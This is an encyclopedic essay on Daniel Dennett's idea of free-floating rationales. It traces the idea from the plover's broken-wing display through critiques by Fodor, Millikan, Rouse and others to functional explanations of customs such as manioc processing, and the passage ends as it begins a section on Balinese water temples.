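# Free-floating rationales and the purposes ascribed to cultural evolution, technology and civilizations

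## What is a reason that nobody has in mind?

A free-floating rationale is a reason that explains why a trait or practice exists and succeeds, although no one, including its bearer, has ever represented that reason. To represent a reason is to have it in mind in some form, as a thought or a plan. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) coined the term for the products of biological evolution, such as animal instincts, and later extended the idea to human culture. Other writers have made similar but bolder claims, ascribing aims to technology or to civilization as a whole. Dennett's original example was a bird, and whether any of these extensions works depends on exactly what he claimed about it.

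When a fox comes near the nest of a plover, a small shorebird, the parent often leaves the eggs and flutters along the ground as if it could not fly. The fox follows what looks like an easy meal, and once it is far enough from the nest, the plover flies away. Ornithologists call this the broken-wing display. Stanford University's *Distraction Displays* describes the bird spreading and dragging a wing or tail as it moves slowly away. It may also call or flash bright feathers. Predators sometimes catch the bird. The behavior is instinctive, not learned, according to an ornithologist in Audubon's *Injury or Illusion*.

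Dennett (1983), in *Intentional Systems in Cognitive Ethology*, asked what a bird would have to think if it really meant to deceive. He wrote a soliloquy for it, a device he took from the biologist Richard Dawkins. Benzon (2015) reproduces the passage in a critical essay, *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales*. The bird would have to reason that it cannot protect its chicks once a predator finds them, and that this predator soon will unless something distracts it. The hope of catching an adult bird might distract the predator, but only if it believed it had a fair chance, which it would if it saw a bird that could not fly. This takes several steps of reasoning about another animal's beliefs, and Dennett thought it extremely unlikely that any bird manages it. He suggested that, more realistically, the bird sees the predator and feels a sudden urge to do a silly dance.

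The soliloquy correctly explains why the dance works, and birds perform the dance today because it worked for their ancestors. Dennett therefore kept the talk of deception but moved the rationale from the individual bird to the evolving genotype, the inherited make-up of the lineage. He said that Mother Nature, rather than the bird or its ancestors, recognised the rationale, and added at once that by Mother Nature he meant nobody.

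He also argued that a rationale of this kind is justified by the predictions it makes. Some moths have spots on their wings that look like eyes and startle birds. Nobody supposes that a moth thought of this, yet a biologist can use the rationale to predict where such spots will occur. They would be useless in a place where bats hunt moths and birds do not, because bats see poorly.

The rationale for the broken-wing display can be checked in a similar way, though Dennett did not do so. *The broken-wing display across birds and the conditions for its evolution* (2022), by de Framond, Brumm and colleagues, found records of the display in 285 species from 52 families, spread so widely across the evolutionary tree of birds that the behaviour probably arose several times independently. The researchers matched each species with a close relative not known to perform the display and tested 16 traits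 that might explain the difference. If the display exists because it fools predators that hunt by sight, it should be more common among birds with exposed nests, and it was. It was also more common far from the equator, where biologists think more of the ground predators hunt by day, although shorter breeding seasons might explain that result too. The rationale fits this broad pattern but leaves much of the detail unexplained. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the height of the nest above the ground made no difference, and the display was slightly more common in dense vegetation than in the open.

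### Selection, function and the intentional stance

Selection is the process by which some variants persist or leave more copies than others because of their effects. For natural selection to work, individuals must differ, offspring must resemble their parents, and some variants must reproduce more than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one plover in a hundred inherits a tendency to drag a wing, and that these birds raise 5 per cent more young than the rest, even after accounting for parents caught by foxes while doing it. If the young take after their parents, the ratio of draggers to non-draggers grows by a factor of 1.05 in each generation. After 100 generations, the ratio is about 130 times what it was and draggers make up about 57 per cent of the population, without any bird needing to know any of this.

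The function of a trait is the effect that explains why selection favoured it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. The broken-wing display also has a side effect. A researcher who surveys Arctic shorebirds told Audubon that the display reliably reveals a nearby nest, so it helps ornithologists find nests. That effect played no part in the spread of the display, so it is not the display's function.

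The intentional stance is Dennett's name for predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Habits*, an article on personhood, explains that one works out what the thing ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett applied this to dogs and chess computers as well as to people. A player who assumes that the computer wants to win and has registered the threat to its queen can predict, without knowing anything about its circuits, that it will move the queen. *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory* quotes a passage in which Dennett held that belief is a perfectly objective phenomenon, but that one can discern it only by adopting this strategy and confirm it only by the strategy's success.

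Dennett first took the stance toward the plover, found the bird too simple to have the beliefs in the soliloquy, and then took the stance toward natural selection instead. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), he defended this move against two critics. He argued that biologists who explain a trait as an adaptation and psychologists who explain an act by beliefs and desires are giving the same sort of explanation, on very different time scales. He thought blind selection and a far-sighted engineer differ in degree, since some engineers work by habit and adopt whatever solution occurs to them.

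In the same reply, Dennett acknowledged that selection only filters the variants that happen to arise, and that nothing ensures a useful one will. One of his critics had claimed that, for snails castrated by a parasite, theory predicts the best defence will emerge. Dennett answered that it will emerge or it will not, and that if it does not, the snails may die out and take the parasite with them. Such rationales are "rationales of hindsight", which explain why an existing trait has lasted but give no assurance that a useful trait will ever appear.

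### From "how come" to "what for"

The English word "why" can mean "how come?", a question about the process that led to something, or "what for?", a question about its purpose. In *The Evolution of Reasons*, Dennett (2014) claimed that at first only "how come?" questions had answers, and that evolution led to a world where "what for?" questions have them too, without any mind intervening. He returned to this account in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017).

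The account begins with the lifeless Earth, which already had cycles such as the seasons, the tides and thousands of chemical reactions that ended where they began. Some structures also lasted longer than others, which Dennett called differential persistence. *Mental Evolution* (2017), a review of the book, describes his example of stones that lie in regular geometric patterns on some cold ground and look like somebody's work. Ice forms between stones and soil, and when it melts it releases some materials faster than others. Over many freezes and thaws, this sorts them. The process explains how the pattern came about, but the pattern has no purpose.

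Some chemical cycles then ran inside membranes. A membrane kept out unrelated processes that would have wrecked the cycle by chance, so the enclosed cycles lasted longer. Rouse, who broadly accepts Dennett's project, adds in *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons* that a membrane must also let things through, because a living cell has to take in energy and get rid of waste. So far this is still an account of persistence, though the cycles persist in a more elaborate way than the stones do.

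Reproduction changes the situation because an unusually stable cell that divides leaves descendants with the same advantage, whereas the stability of an unusually stable pattern of stones is lost when the pattern breaks up. Later improvements can build on the cell's advantage. After enough generations, cells have membranes of a certain kind because earlier membranes of that kind kept disruption out. The trait exists because of what it does, so the question of what it is for now has an answer. It also makes sense to call the design good or bad, which it would not for the stones.

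Dennett called such answers reasons. The reviewer in *Mental Evolution* thinks he was recommending a way to use the word more than drawing a conclusion from an argument, and philosophers still dispute whether such reasons are real or only a convenient way to talk. Dennett compared them to numbers and centres of gravity, and asteroids had centres of gravity before any physicist thought of the idea.

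### Competence without comprehension

Dennett called what selection produces "competence without comprehension". Competence is the ability to achieve a goal, such as finding food or solving an equation, and comprehension is a grasp of why the method works. Dennett liked to compare a termite mound with the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, which it can closely resemble. Both have their shape for reasons, but only Gaudí could think about his reasons and revise them.

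Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, credited the insight to Charles Darwin and Alan Turing. In 1868 a hostile critic complained that, on Darwin's theory, one can make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thought the critic had understood Darwin exactly and was wrong only to be outraged. Turing later made the corresponding point about calculation, that a machine can compute perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

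Dennett drew from this the rule that we should not credit an animal with comprehension if competence alone can explain what it does. A good example is the seemingly clever way chicks pester a parent for food. The biologist Niko Tinbergen showed that they respond in the same way to almost anything of roughly the size and shape of the parent's beak. In *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*, Clatterbuck (2018) points out that the rule rests on strong assumptions about what kinds of minds exist and how they evolved, so it cannot settle every case.

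Plovers are a harder case than Tinbergen's chicks. Gómez-Serrano, a researcher who studies them, told The Scientist that a plover at lower risk may fake an injury while running, which makes escape easier. If nothing seems to work, or the predator is right beside the nest, the plover may perform the display on the spot, close to the predator. A bird that adjusts its behaviour in this way has more than a single fixed reflex, but it may still have no idea why an injured bird attracts a fox.

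### Why the idea might apply to culture

Cultural evolution is change over time in socially learned beliefs, skills, norms and institutions. Researchers study it as variation, transmission and selection. A meme, as Dawkins defined it in 1976, is a unit of culture that is copied from mind to mind and may spread whether or not it helps the people who carry it. Examples include recipes, tunes and slogans.

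Dennett thought that free-floating rationales carry over to culture because selection can work without genes. It requires variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction, and memes can supply all three. Memes can also be copied without instructions. In Dennett's version of the legend that Marco Polo brought noodles from China, Polo might just have carried home a jar of them and put some in hot water. Italian cooks could then have worked out the recipe, and others could have copied the cooks.

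*Mental Evolution* gives a more serious example, from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. In the mid-nineteenth century, an Aboriginal people in Australia ate flour ground from the tough spore cases of a fern. Their recipe was long, and nobody knew which few steps made the flour fit to eat. One of those steps was mixing the flour with ash. Selection among versions of the recipe could explain this step. Genes do not explain it, because cooking is not an instinct, and neither does any cook's understanding. The same approach can explain how a harmful idea spreads, as when news of one suicide prompts others, and Dennett later applied it to religion.

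Unlike plover behaviour, culture passes through minds capable of comprehension. Dennett thought that memes at first spread much as viruses do, and that people only gradually learned to criticise them and then to design them. A custom may therefore have a rationale that no one ever grasped, one that a founder understood and later generations forgot, or one that everybody knows. Only the first is free-floating, and showing that a real custom has such a rationale takes evidence about its history. The reviewer complains that Dennett lets nearly every interesting feature of natural selection vary when he applies it to culture, which sometimes makes it hard to tell what the theory rules out.

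### A cause, a function and a wish

When people discuss what evolution or culture is "for", they often conflate three claims: that a pattern has a cause, that it has a function, and that someone wants or values its result. The plover example shows how much these claims differ.

To say that the display has a cause is to say only that some process produces it. The plover sees the fox, its nervous system responds, and it drags its wing. The stones on the frozen ground have a cause in the same sense. Hardly anyone would deny that a given pattern has a cause, and it can have one whether or not it is good for anything.

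The claim that the display has a function is a claim about history, and it could have been false. If wing-dragging were just the clumsy movement of a frightened bird, torn between fleeing and staying with its eggs, and had never affected how many chicks survived, it would have a cause but no function. Comparisons across species, like the one by de Framond and colleagues, bear on this question because they test whether the display occurs where its supposed effect would matter.

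The claim that someone wants the result needs evidence about that individual's mind. The fox certainly does not want to end up far from the nest with nothing to eat. The parent may want its chicks to live, and some evidence that it does is that plovers take greater risks when milder tactics fail, though a flexible instinct might produce the same behaviour. The function of the display cannot settle whether the parent wants this, because the display would have the same function in a bird that wanted nothing.

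Even if a plover wants its chicks to live, that wish differs somewhat from what selection favours. A selected outcome is a state of affairs that a selection process tends to bring about, whether or not anyone wants it. Here it is a population of plovers in which wing-dragging is common. A held value is something that a person or an organised group cares about, as shown by their choices, reasons and considered endorsement. The parent's wish, if it has one, is at most a simple relative of a held value, and it concerns the parent's own chicks, not how common a behaviour is among plovers. The selected outcome can also harm the parent, since the display can spread even though foxes eat some of the parents that perform it.

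Dennett wrote that evolution "chose" the display for a "reason" and that natural selection "endorses" reasons. As Benzon shows by quoting him at length, he put these words in quotation marks and explained that selection has no mind and no reasons of its own. A reader who ignores the quotation marks can easily mistake a function for a preference, which selection cannot have.

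## Are such reasons real or only a way of speaking?

Dennett thought that a free-floating rationale is about as real, and as harmless, as a centre of gravity. He described a centre of gravity as having no mass, colour or other physical property except its position, and he was willing to call it a theorist's fiction. Nobody could find one by taking an object apart, but a ship may capsize if its builder gets the position of its centre of gravity wrong.

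Dennett's fullest defence of such things concerns beliefs, not evolution. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) argues for mild realism, a position between saying that beliefs exist in the way viruses do and saying that they do not exist at all. Many philosophers had assumed that these were the only two options. Dennett declined to discuss whether abstract objects exist in general, because the answer would be the same for useful and useless ones. His example of a useless one was "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. Its position is as exact as that of any centre of gravity, but no science needs it. Centres of gravity deserve to be taken seriously because they help physicists describe real forces.

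Dennett's criterion is that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than an item-by-item list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". His example is a picture made of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so the picture shows five black bars. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot, while sending the rule takes far fewer. If random errors have flipped some of the dots, the message must also identify them. The best possible code for random errors needs on average H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per dot, where p is the chance that a given dot has flipped. For the whole picture, that comes to about 73 bits with 1 per cent errors and about 730 with 25 per cent. At 50 per cent it reaches 900, so there is no saving, and the bars have disappeared.

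Patterns of this kind can go unnoticed, and people can be wrong about them. Dennett thought the same was true of the purposes biologists find in nature. In a 1990 passage that the American philosopher Ruth Millikan quotes in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, he conceded that one could describe every process of selection without mentioning purposes, but said that one would then miss a pattern that allows prediction. An anatomist who knows that the heart is for pumping will expect it to have one-way valves and will expect trouble when a valve leaks. Aristotle was wrong about a purpose of this kind when he thought that the brain was for cooling the body.

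Rouse recalls a distinction of Dennett's that clarifies the position. A view can be lovely by human standards even if no human ever sees it, but nobody is a suspect until someone suspects them. Rationales are like the view. Only creatures that deal in reasons can understand them, but they would have existed even if no such creature had evolved.

However, the criterion is generous, perhaps too generous. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, objected that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate for Dennett's purposes. James McAllister had a similar worry about the work of two other philosophers of science. Data contain many patterns, and someone has to explain which of them are evidence of anything. Biologists face this problem whenever a trait has several effects or several descriptions fit the same effect, because each effect or description may shorten the record.

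### Fodor's objection and Sober's toy

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, built an argument against the theory of natural selection on this difficulty. His example is a frog that snaps at flies. Suppose that, where the frog lives, all the small black dots that pass by are flies. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at black dots will then make the same movements and catch the same meals. Fodor asked what could make it true that selection favoured one habit and not the other. His argument runs roughly as follows:

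1. To explain why a population has a trait, a biologist must say what there was selection *for*, and not only which animals survived.
2. If two traits always occur together, selection for one differs from selection for the other only in what would have happened had the traits come apart.
3. Only two things could settle what would have happened: the intentions of an agent who does the selecting, or laws about which traits win against which.
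4. Natural selection has no agent, and there are probably no such laws.
5. Therefore the theory of natural selection cannot explain why populations have the traits they have.

The first premise rests on the logical point that "selection for" a trait, like belief, is sensitive to how the trait is described. If elephants live in Africa, anyone who picks out elephants also picks out things that live in Africa. But selection for big ears would not be selection for living in Africa, even if all and only the animals with big ears lived there. Similarly, a person can believe that the evening star is bright without believing that Venus is.

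Fodor illustrated the role of intentions with a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell at market. The flowers that fetch the best prices may also have the most elaborate roots, but she selects for price because that is what she has in mind. If buyers came to prefer plants with short roots, she would breed those. Natural selection has no intentions, so nobody can appeal to them to settle which of two linked traits it selects for.

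He thought laws were no more promising. Being green helps an animal on a green background, unless the camouflage also hides it from mates. Being large helps some animals, and being small helps others. An animal also survives or dies as a whole, so the value of any one trait depends on the rest of its body.

If Fodor is right, free-floating rationales face a serious problem, because a rationale has to identify the effect that explains the trait. But his third premise leaves something out, as a toy described by the philosopher Elliott Sober shows. A closed tube contains balls of several sizes, and the shelves across it have holes that get smaller towards the bottom. When a child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls reach the lowest level. All the smallest balls, and no others, are green. The toy therefore selects green balls, but it selects them for their size. A small red ball would fall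 through and a large green one would get stuck, because the holes, which have no intentions, let balls through according to size.

Fodor discussed a version of this example with round red pebbles and a filter with round holes. He agreed that the filter's structure determines which pebbles would have passed, but replied that this is a matter of mechanics and not of any law of selection. He also argued that competition, which is central to Darwinian selection, plays no part in it, since the filter would work the same way with only one pebble.

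The reply concedes too much, because if the structure of a mechanism can settle what would have happened, then agents and laws are not the only things that can. In the frog's case, digestion plays the same role as the holes. Flies nourish a frog and black pellets do not, so a frog that ate only pellets would starve, however many dots it caught. Competition matters too, since a frog's success depends partly on how well its neighbours eat, but the neighbours also have to digest their food. In any case, Fodor held that biologists can explain why particular animals outdid their rivals, but only after the event. Dennett had already accepted something close to this when he spoke of rationales of hindsight.

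The toy's holes show that size matters and colour does not, but they do not show whether the selection is for being small, for being under a centimetre across or for fitting through these particular holes. If two properties had to occur together in all circumstances, no mechanism could select for one rather than the other. Anyone can open the toy and inspect the shelves, or drop in a red ball. Nobody can do that with the frog's ancestors, so a biologist may have to guess at the mechanism from its results.

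### How definite a function is

Dennett accepted much uncertainty of this sort, and thought that some of it would remain even if we had all the evidence. He was following the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that two conflicting translations of a foreign language could both fit everything its speakers do. A translator could make up for an odd reading of one word by adjusting the readings of others. Dennett thought that ascribing beliefs to people leaves similar room for interpretation. He also used the intentional stance to work out what evolution has designed, so he thought that there is some room for interpretation there too.

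Millikan thinks Dennett put the stances in the wrong order, and that his design stance is more basic than his intentional stance. In the design stance, one predicts that a thing will do what its design is for. A person who recognises a smoke alarm can predict that it will sound when there is smoke, without knowing what is inside it. Quine's problem arises because each belief gets part of its meaning from other beliefs, so an interpreter can redistribute the meanings. Natural selection has no beliefs and draws no inferences, so an interpreter has nothing to redistribute. What something was selected for depends on what happened in the past, and she thinks the answer is usually definite within fairly narrow limits.

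Millikan accepts that some functions are indefinite, but thinks each case has its own local cause. A peacock's tail helps attract a mate and also plays a part in flight, and its size and shape are an awkward compromise between the two. If the climate swings between ice ages and warm periods, a trait may end up as a compromise between a form suited to the cold and one suited to the warmth. The frog is a milder case. Millikan rules out "small black speck" as a description of what the frog's eye is for detecting, because a fly's blackness plays no part in how eating it helps the frog leave offspring. She sees no principled way to choose between "fly", "food" and "certain protein molecules". For most purposes the choice hardly matters, since biologists who prefer different words can still agree about everything that happened to frogs.

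Millikan also distinguishes a history that leaves little evidence from one in which there is no fact to find. This seems right, and it answers part of Fodor's argument that selection cannot run a controlled experiment, since whether a fly feeds a frog does not depend on anyone testing it. But her view also makes every claim about function a claim about the past, sometimes the very distant past. We may know exactly what would make such a claim true and still be unable to find out whether it is.

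### Doing without Mother Nature

Christopher von Bülow (2014) argues in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances* that biologists don't need to treat natural selection as an agent, even if functions are real and fairly definite. His argument concerns whether natural selection could be wrong. Suppose that good eyesight helps the animals in some population to reproduce. To say that Mother Nature "believes" this can only mean that the keen-sighted animals leave more young. For the belief to be false, animals with poor sight would have to do better by luck, perhaps because lightning kept striking the others. That could happen in a small group, but in a large population over many generations it is so unlikely that biologists who thought they saw it would look for a hidden drawback of good eyesight.

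Mother Nature's settled beliefs would therefore always agree with the facts, so citing them adds nothing to an explanation. "She chose good eyesight because she believed it would help" explains no more than "good eyesight spread because it helped". But if a driver fails to stop because he mistook the clutch for the brake, nobody can explain what he did without mentioning the mistake. Small populations do lose useful variants by chance, so von Bülow may exaggerate how reliable selection is, but chance explains those losses and a false belief would not explain them any better. He describes his arguments as persuasive but not compelling.

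In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett proposed a general rule that supports a similar conclusion. He would allow talk of beliefs and wants only where it brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Von Bülow's example of breaking such a rule is saying that an oxygen atom "wants" to complete its outer shell of electrons, and the chemistry is just as easy to follow without ascribing a want to the atom.

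Von Bülow suggests replacing Mother Nature with a "selection stance", in which one considers only a process that tends to increase some quality and whatever promotes that quality. The plover's rationale then becomes a chain of facts about how looking injured helps it leave more young. He argues that the chain is real as long as some possible observer could grasp and use it. To work out the chain, a biologist still has to think about what the fox notices and wants. That means taking the intentional stance towards a fox, which is much easier to defend than taking it towards evolution.

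Benzon would drop the rationales as well. In *Dan Dennett, "Everybody talks that way"* (2015), he calls them redundant, an elaborate name for a pattern that the biologist has already spotted. He denies that they make anything more predictable, and adds that even a successful prediction is not an explanation. Astronomers could predict the movements of the planets before Newton derived them from physical laws. To explain why a bird pretends to be hurt, one has to work out how each alternative would help or harm each animal involved. Benzon suspects that imagined soliloquies come easily to biologists because people have powerful mental abilities for dealing with one another and reuse them for other problems. Ancient orators did something similar when they memorised a speech by imagining a walk through a temple. The guess is plausible, but he offers little evidence that this happens in biology.

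Calling the term "free-floating rationale" redundant is a weaker criticism than calling it false. If it is only another name for a pattern, the pattern still exists. The term is also useful for saying that a reason exists but that nobody has it in mind. Benzon is right, though, that the advantages and disadvantages provide the whole explanation, so a writer who names a rationale without describing them has not explained anything.

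Fodor thought that the metaphor had already misled people. He quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that natural selection "cares only about the long-term fate of entities that replicate". Fodor answered that natural selection doesn't care about anything and just happens. He observed that nobody has thought it useful to posit a "Granny Gravity" who prefers that falling objects accelerate at thirty-two feet per second squared. He also complained that writers who put their metaphors in quotation marks when challenged make it hard to tell what they are claiming. This complaint applies to Dennett too, despite his disclaimer about Mother Nature.

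The Australian philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gave a related warning in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), that describing evolution in terms of agents and agendas appeals to habits of mind that are hard to control. One such habit is to imagine a large, benevolent agent who arranges everything for the best. Another, which he called paranoid, is to imagine hidden agents whose agendas conflict with our interests. He counted stories about demonic possession, selfish genes and memes as examples. The paranoid habit could damage research. A claim about function can be shown to be false if, for example, a trait is no more common where its supposed effect would be useful, but someone who believes in a hidden agenda can treat the same result as evidence that the agenda is well hidden.

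### Having a reason and giving one

Alex Rosenberg, another American philosopher, would drop talk of purpose from science altogether. In an exchange of letters with Dennett, he argued that Darwin's theory explains purposes away. A reason that nobody has ever represented does not seem able to cause anything, so Rosenberg asked how natural selection turns a reason into a cause if purposes are real.

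Dennett argued that a reason can be real without causing anything. Bears have a good reason to hibernate and trees have a good reason to grow tall, but neither represents those reasons, and the reasons do not cause what they do. On his view, only a representation of a reason can be a cause, as when somebody takes an umbrella because she expects rain. Bears hibernate because bears that slept through earlier winters survived more often and passed on the tendency. Rosenberg accepts this account, so he and Dennett agree about the mechanism and disagree about whether "purpose" is a good word for what it produces.

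Claims about how a thing should work do have some use. Millikan remarks that a clothes dryer's wiring diagram shows how the dryer should work, and that its owner will need the diagram when the dryer doesn't work that way. A list of causes can describe everything a diseased heart does, but to say that the heart is failing, one has to compare it with what past hearts did that led to there being hearts now. A claim about function requires only this comparison. It does not require evolution to want anything from the heart, which Rosenberg could correctly deny.

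Rouse accepts that living things have goals in the sense that they can succeed or fail at maintaining themselves and their lineages. But he objects that Dennett conflates several senses of "reason". There are reasons why certain molecules bond, but they are not reasons for the molecules to bond. A chess player has a reason to move a threatened piece, because she would otherwise lose it. She also has a reason to care about losing it, because she wants to win and because of whatever winning means in her life. According to Rouse, the only thing at stake for other organisms is the continuation of their lineage, in whatever form it takes. This does not determine how they ought to continue it, so he concludes that they do not have distinct reasons for the particular things they do.

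He supports this with cases in which it is hard to say what an animal's reason would be. Honeybees steer by the sun, which is about half a degree across and gives unpolarised light, but after days of doing so, a forager will accept a fully polarised green triangle 15 degrees wide in its place. When a prairie dog dives into its hole because a child's kite has cast a shadow, the philosopher Robert Cummins describes it as mistaking the kite for a predator. The philosopher John Haugeland answered that one could just as fairly call the animal skittish, in which case it hasn't mistaken the kite for something else. Rouse also discusses the gene variant that protects against malaria when a child inherits one copy and causes sickle-cell anaemia when a child inherits two. The protection explains why the variant persists in a population, but it gives no reason for any child to inherit two copies.

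These examples weaken claims about what animals think more than claims about function. Whether the prairie dog is mistaken or merely jumpy, the function of its dive is still to escape predators. The sickle-cell case does show that biologists must specify whose rationale they mean, since a fact about a population need not be a reason for any of its members. Dennett had partly done this when he moved the plover's rationale from the bird to its lineage.

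Giving a reason takes much more than having one in Dennett's sense. The speaker has to pick out something that other people can also pick out, and has to respond if they object. Rouse thinks this ability developed because human life came to include many interdependent practices, such as farming, trade, worship and family life, and people needed ways to notice and settle conflicts between their commitments in different practices. A farmer who can say why she leaves a field fallow can be asked whether the reason still holds now that she has bought fertiliser, and she may change her mind. Dennett could accept most of this, as Rouse acknowledges, because he too held that only humans, as far as anyone knows, make their reasons explicit. But they disagree about whether what other animals have should be called reasons.

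Claims about function are true or false whichever side of the disagreement is right, and either way a function is not somebody's wish. Fodor asked whether natural selection favours creatures that really care about their children or creatures that care only about spreading their genes. If genes had preferences, he said, one could find out which kind of creature they prefer, but they have none. Suppose a biologist shows that parents in some species feed their young because well-fed young survived more often in the past. That would be a true claim about what the feeding is for, and it would have been true before anyone thought of it. As with the plover's display, it would leave open what the parent wants, if it wants anything.

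## When does a custom have a purpose its followers do not know?

A biologist can support a claim about what the heart is for by pointing to heredity and to the countless animals whose survival depended on their hearts, but a sociologist explaining what a rain dance is for usually has no comparable evidence. The American sociologist Robert Merton suggested that the rain ceremonies of the Hopi, a people of Arizona, strengthened the group by bringing its scattered members together, whether or not they affected the rain. Even if he was right, it does not follow that the Hopi held the ceremonies because of this effect. Similarly, plovers help ornithologists find nests when they drag their wings, but that is not why they do it.

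The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster and the political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued for years about what would justify that "because". Both took Marx seriously, and Marx's theory of history relies on explanations of this kind. On Cohen's reading, for example, a society has its system of property because that system helps its technology develop. Cohen defended such explanations, while Elster thought social science had almost no use for them and that Marxists should turn to game theory instead.

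Elster objected to a principle that he traced to Merton. AcaWiki's *Functional Explanation*, a summary of a chapter in which he discussed it, gives the principle as follows: when a social phenomenon has consequences that are "beneficial, unintended and unrecognized", those consequences can also explain it. Elster thought this left out the most important requirement. On his account, an effect Y explains why a group Z keeps up a practice X only if:

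1. Y really is an effect of X.
2. Y is good for Z.
3. The people who carry out X do not intend Y.
4. The people in Z do not recognise Y, or at least do not recognise that X causes it.
5. Y keeps X going, through a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

If people hold a dance to cheer everyone up, and it does, their intention explains the dance without any appeal to function. The third and fourth conditions exclude such cases. An unintended benefit explains a custom only through the feedback loop, which is usually the hardest part to establish. Elster's best candidate came from economics. In it, firms set prices by rules of thumb that their owners have never examined. Firms whose rules happen to be profitable expand, and the others go bankrupt. Eventually most surviving firms have profitable rules, and they have them because the rules are profitable, even if no owner knows this. To explain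 the rain dance in the same way, a sociologist would have to show that cohesion leads to more dancing, perhaps because groups that did not dance broke up and their members joined groups that did.

Elster complained that Marxists assumed, and rarely tried to show, that every institution in a capitalist society survives because it serves capitalism. If a policy plainly hurt business at the time, they said it served business in the long run. Anyone who can choose the time span after seeing the evidence can find a benefit in almost anything.

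Cohen agreed that some mechanism must connect a practice with its benefit, but denied that one has to know the mechanism before giving a functional explanation. He called functional explanations a kind of consequence explanation, in which a thing's tendency to have a certain effect explains why it is there. The cohesion that follows a dance cannot have caused the dance, but it may have been true beforehand that dancing would bind the group together, and that fact can help explain the dance. If groups regularly take up dancing when it would bind them together, and seldom do otherwise, that is some evidence that they dance because it has this effect.

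He pointed out that naturalists before Darwin had good reason to think that animals have certain organs because the organs are useful, though none of them knew how usefulness could produce an organ. Similarly, an economist might find that factories grow large in just those industries where large factories produce more cheaply. She could reasonably conclude that they grow because of the savings, and only later find out whether the owners had calculated the savings or small factories had gone out of business.

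Elster replied that a third factor could produce the same correlation. For example, long, idle winters might make dancing most useful for binding a village together, and might also make people dance out of boredom. Dances would then turn up where they are useful, but boredom would explain them. Researchers could discover this only by looking more closely at how people come to dance.

The two positions are closer than they seem, since Elster was mostly concerned with what has to be true and Cohen with what one has to know, and a feedback loop can exist before anyone finds it. But social science is in a weaker position than Cohen's comparison with biology suggests. A biologist who finds a useful trait can appeal to natural selection, which has produced useful traits many times. A useful custom might have spread because its followers prospered, because a king imposed it or because somebody worked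 out that it would be useful. A correlation between the custom and the benefit does not favour any of these explanations, and only some of them would give the custom a purpose that its followers do not know.

### Bitter manioc

Joseph Henrich, the anthropologist who described the Aboriginal recipe for fern flour, gives a better-known example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Bitter varieties of manioc, a tropical root also called cassava, contain compounds that release cyanide, which protects the plant against pests and makes the raw root dangerous to eat. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon rely on these varieties. The women scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate the fibre and starch from the liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but leave the solids for about two more days before baking them into bread.

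Most of this work looks unnecessary, because boiling the roots would alone remove the bitter taste and prevent the vomiting and stomach pains that follow a large dose of cyanide. But enough poison can remain to damage the thyroid gland and the nerves over several years. A woman who dropped the extra steps would save hours of work and the food would taste fine. If someone fell ill years later, she would have little reason to suspect the manioc. Henrich concludes that a person who thought for herself about each step would probably do worse than one who copied her mother.

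Chemical measurements show that the procedure removes cyanide, and events in Africa suggest that people who eat manioc without it risk poisoning. Traders brought manioc there from South America but did not bring the Amazonian methods. Many African communities developed good methods of their own, usually involving long soaking, yet chronic cyanide poisoning remains a problem in some places. Around 1990, researchers in what was then Zaire studied villages with outbreaks of konzo, a disease that suddenly and permanently cripples the legs. A new road had made it profitable to sell manioc in the city, and villagers in a hurry had cut the soaking time from about three days to one.

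This evidence supports Elster's first two conditions, that the practice has the effect and that the effect is good for people. The feedback loop is less certain. Families that prepared manioc badly may have been sicker and raised fewer children, or their neighbours may have preferred to copy healthier households. Either process could preserve a step that nobody understood, but nobody observed either one in the Amazon. In Zaire, people dropped a step even though the harm was severe, so any such loop can be slow.

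The cooks' ignorance is also easy to exaggerate. Amazonian peoples distinguish bitter manioc from sweet, know that the juice of the bitter kind is poisonous, and often just boil the sweet kind. So they process bitter manioc partly to make it safe. They may not know that a root can still be harmful after it has stopped tasting bitter, or which of the steps deals with that danger. If so, they know the purpose of the procedure as a whole but not the rationale for the two days of waiting.

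Even the waiting might have another explanation. Washing and settling the pulp yields starch and flour with a particular texture, and people may keep the step because they like the bread. Protection from chronic poisoning would then be a side effect. Researchers could test this by comparing communities that make similar bread from roots with different amounts of poison. If communities with more poisonous roots wait longer, even where people have never heard of chronic poisoning, the health benefit probably helps to explain the wait.

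Henrich cites manioc as evidence that people can pass on a technique effectively without understanding why it works. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* replies that they can do so only while circumstances stay the same. The paper borrows Plato's example of travellers to the town of Larissa. Someone who has memorised the road will arrive just as surely as someone who knows why it is the right road, but only the second can adjust if something changes. The Zairean villagers were like the first traveller when the new road gave them a reason to hurry. If they had known what the second and third days of soaking were for, they could at least have weighed the risk against the money.

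### The water temples of Bali

Rice irrigation in Bali looks at first like a similar case, except that it involves a goddess. Balinese farmers grow rice on terraces fed by canals and tunnels, and those who share a water source belong to an association called a subak. Temples stand at important points in the irrigation system, from small shrines near the fields to a great temple beside a crater lake, where the goddess of the lake is said to provide the water. Representatives of the subaks meet at the temples and agree on when to plant, and festivals mark the stages of the crop.

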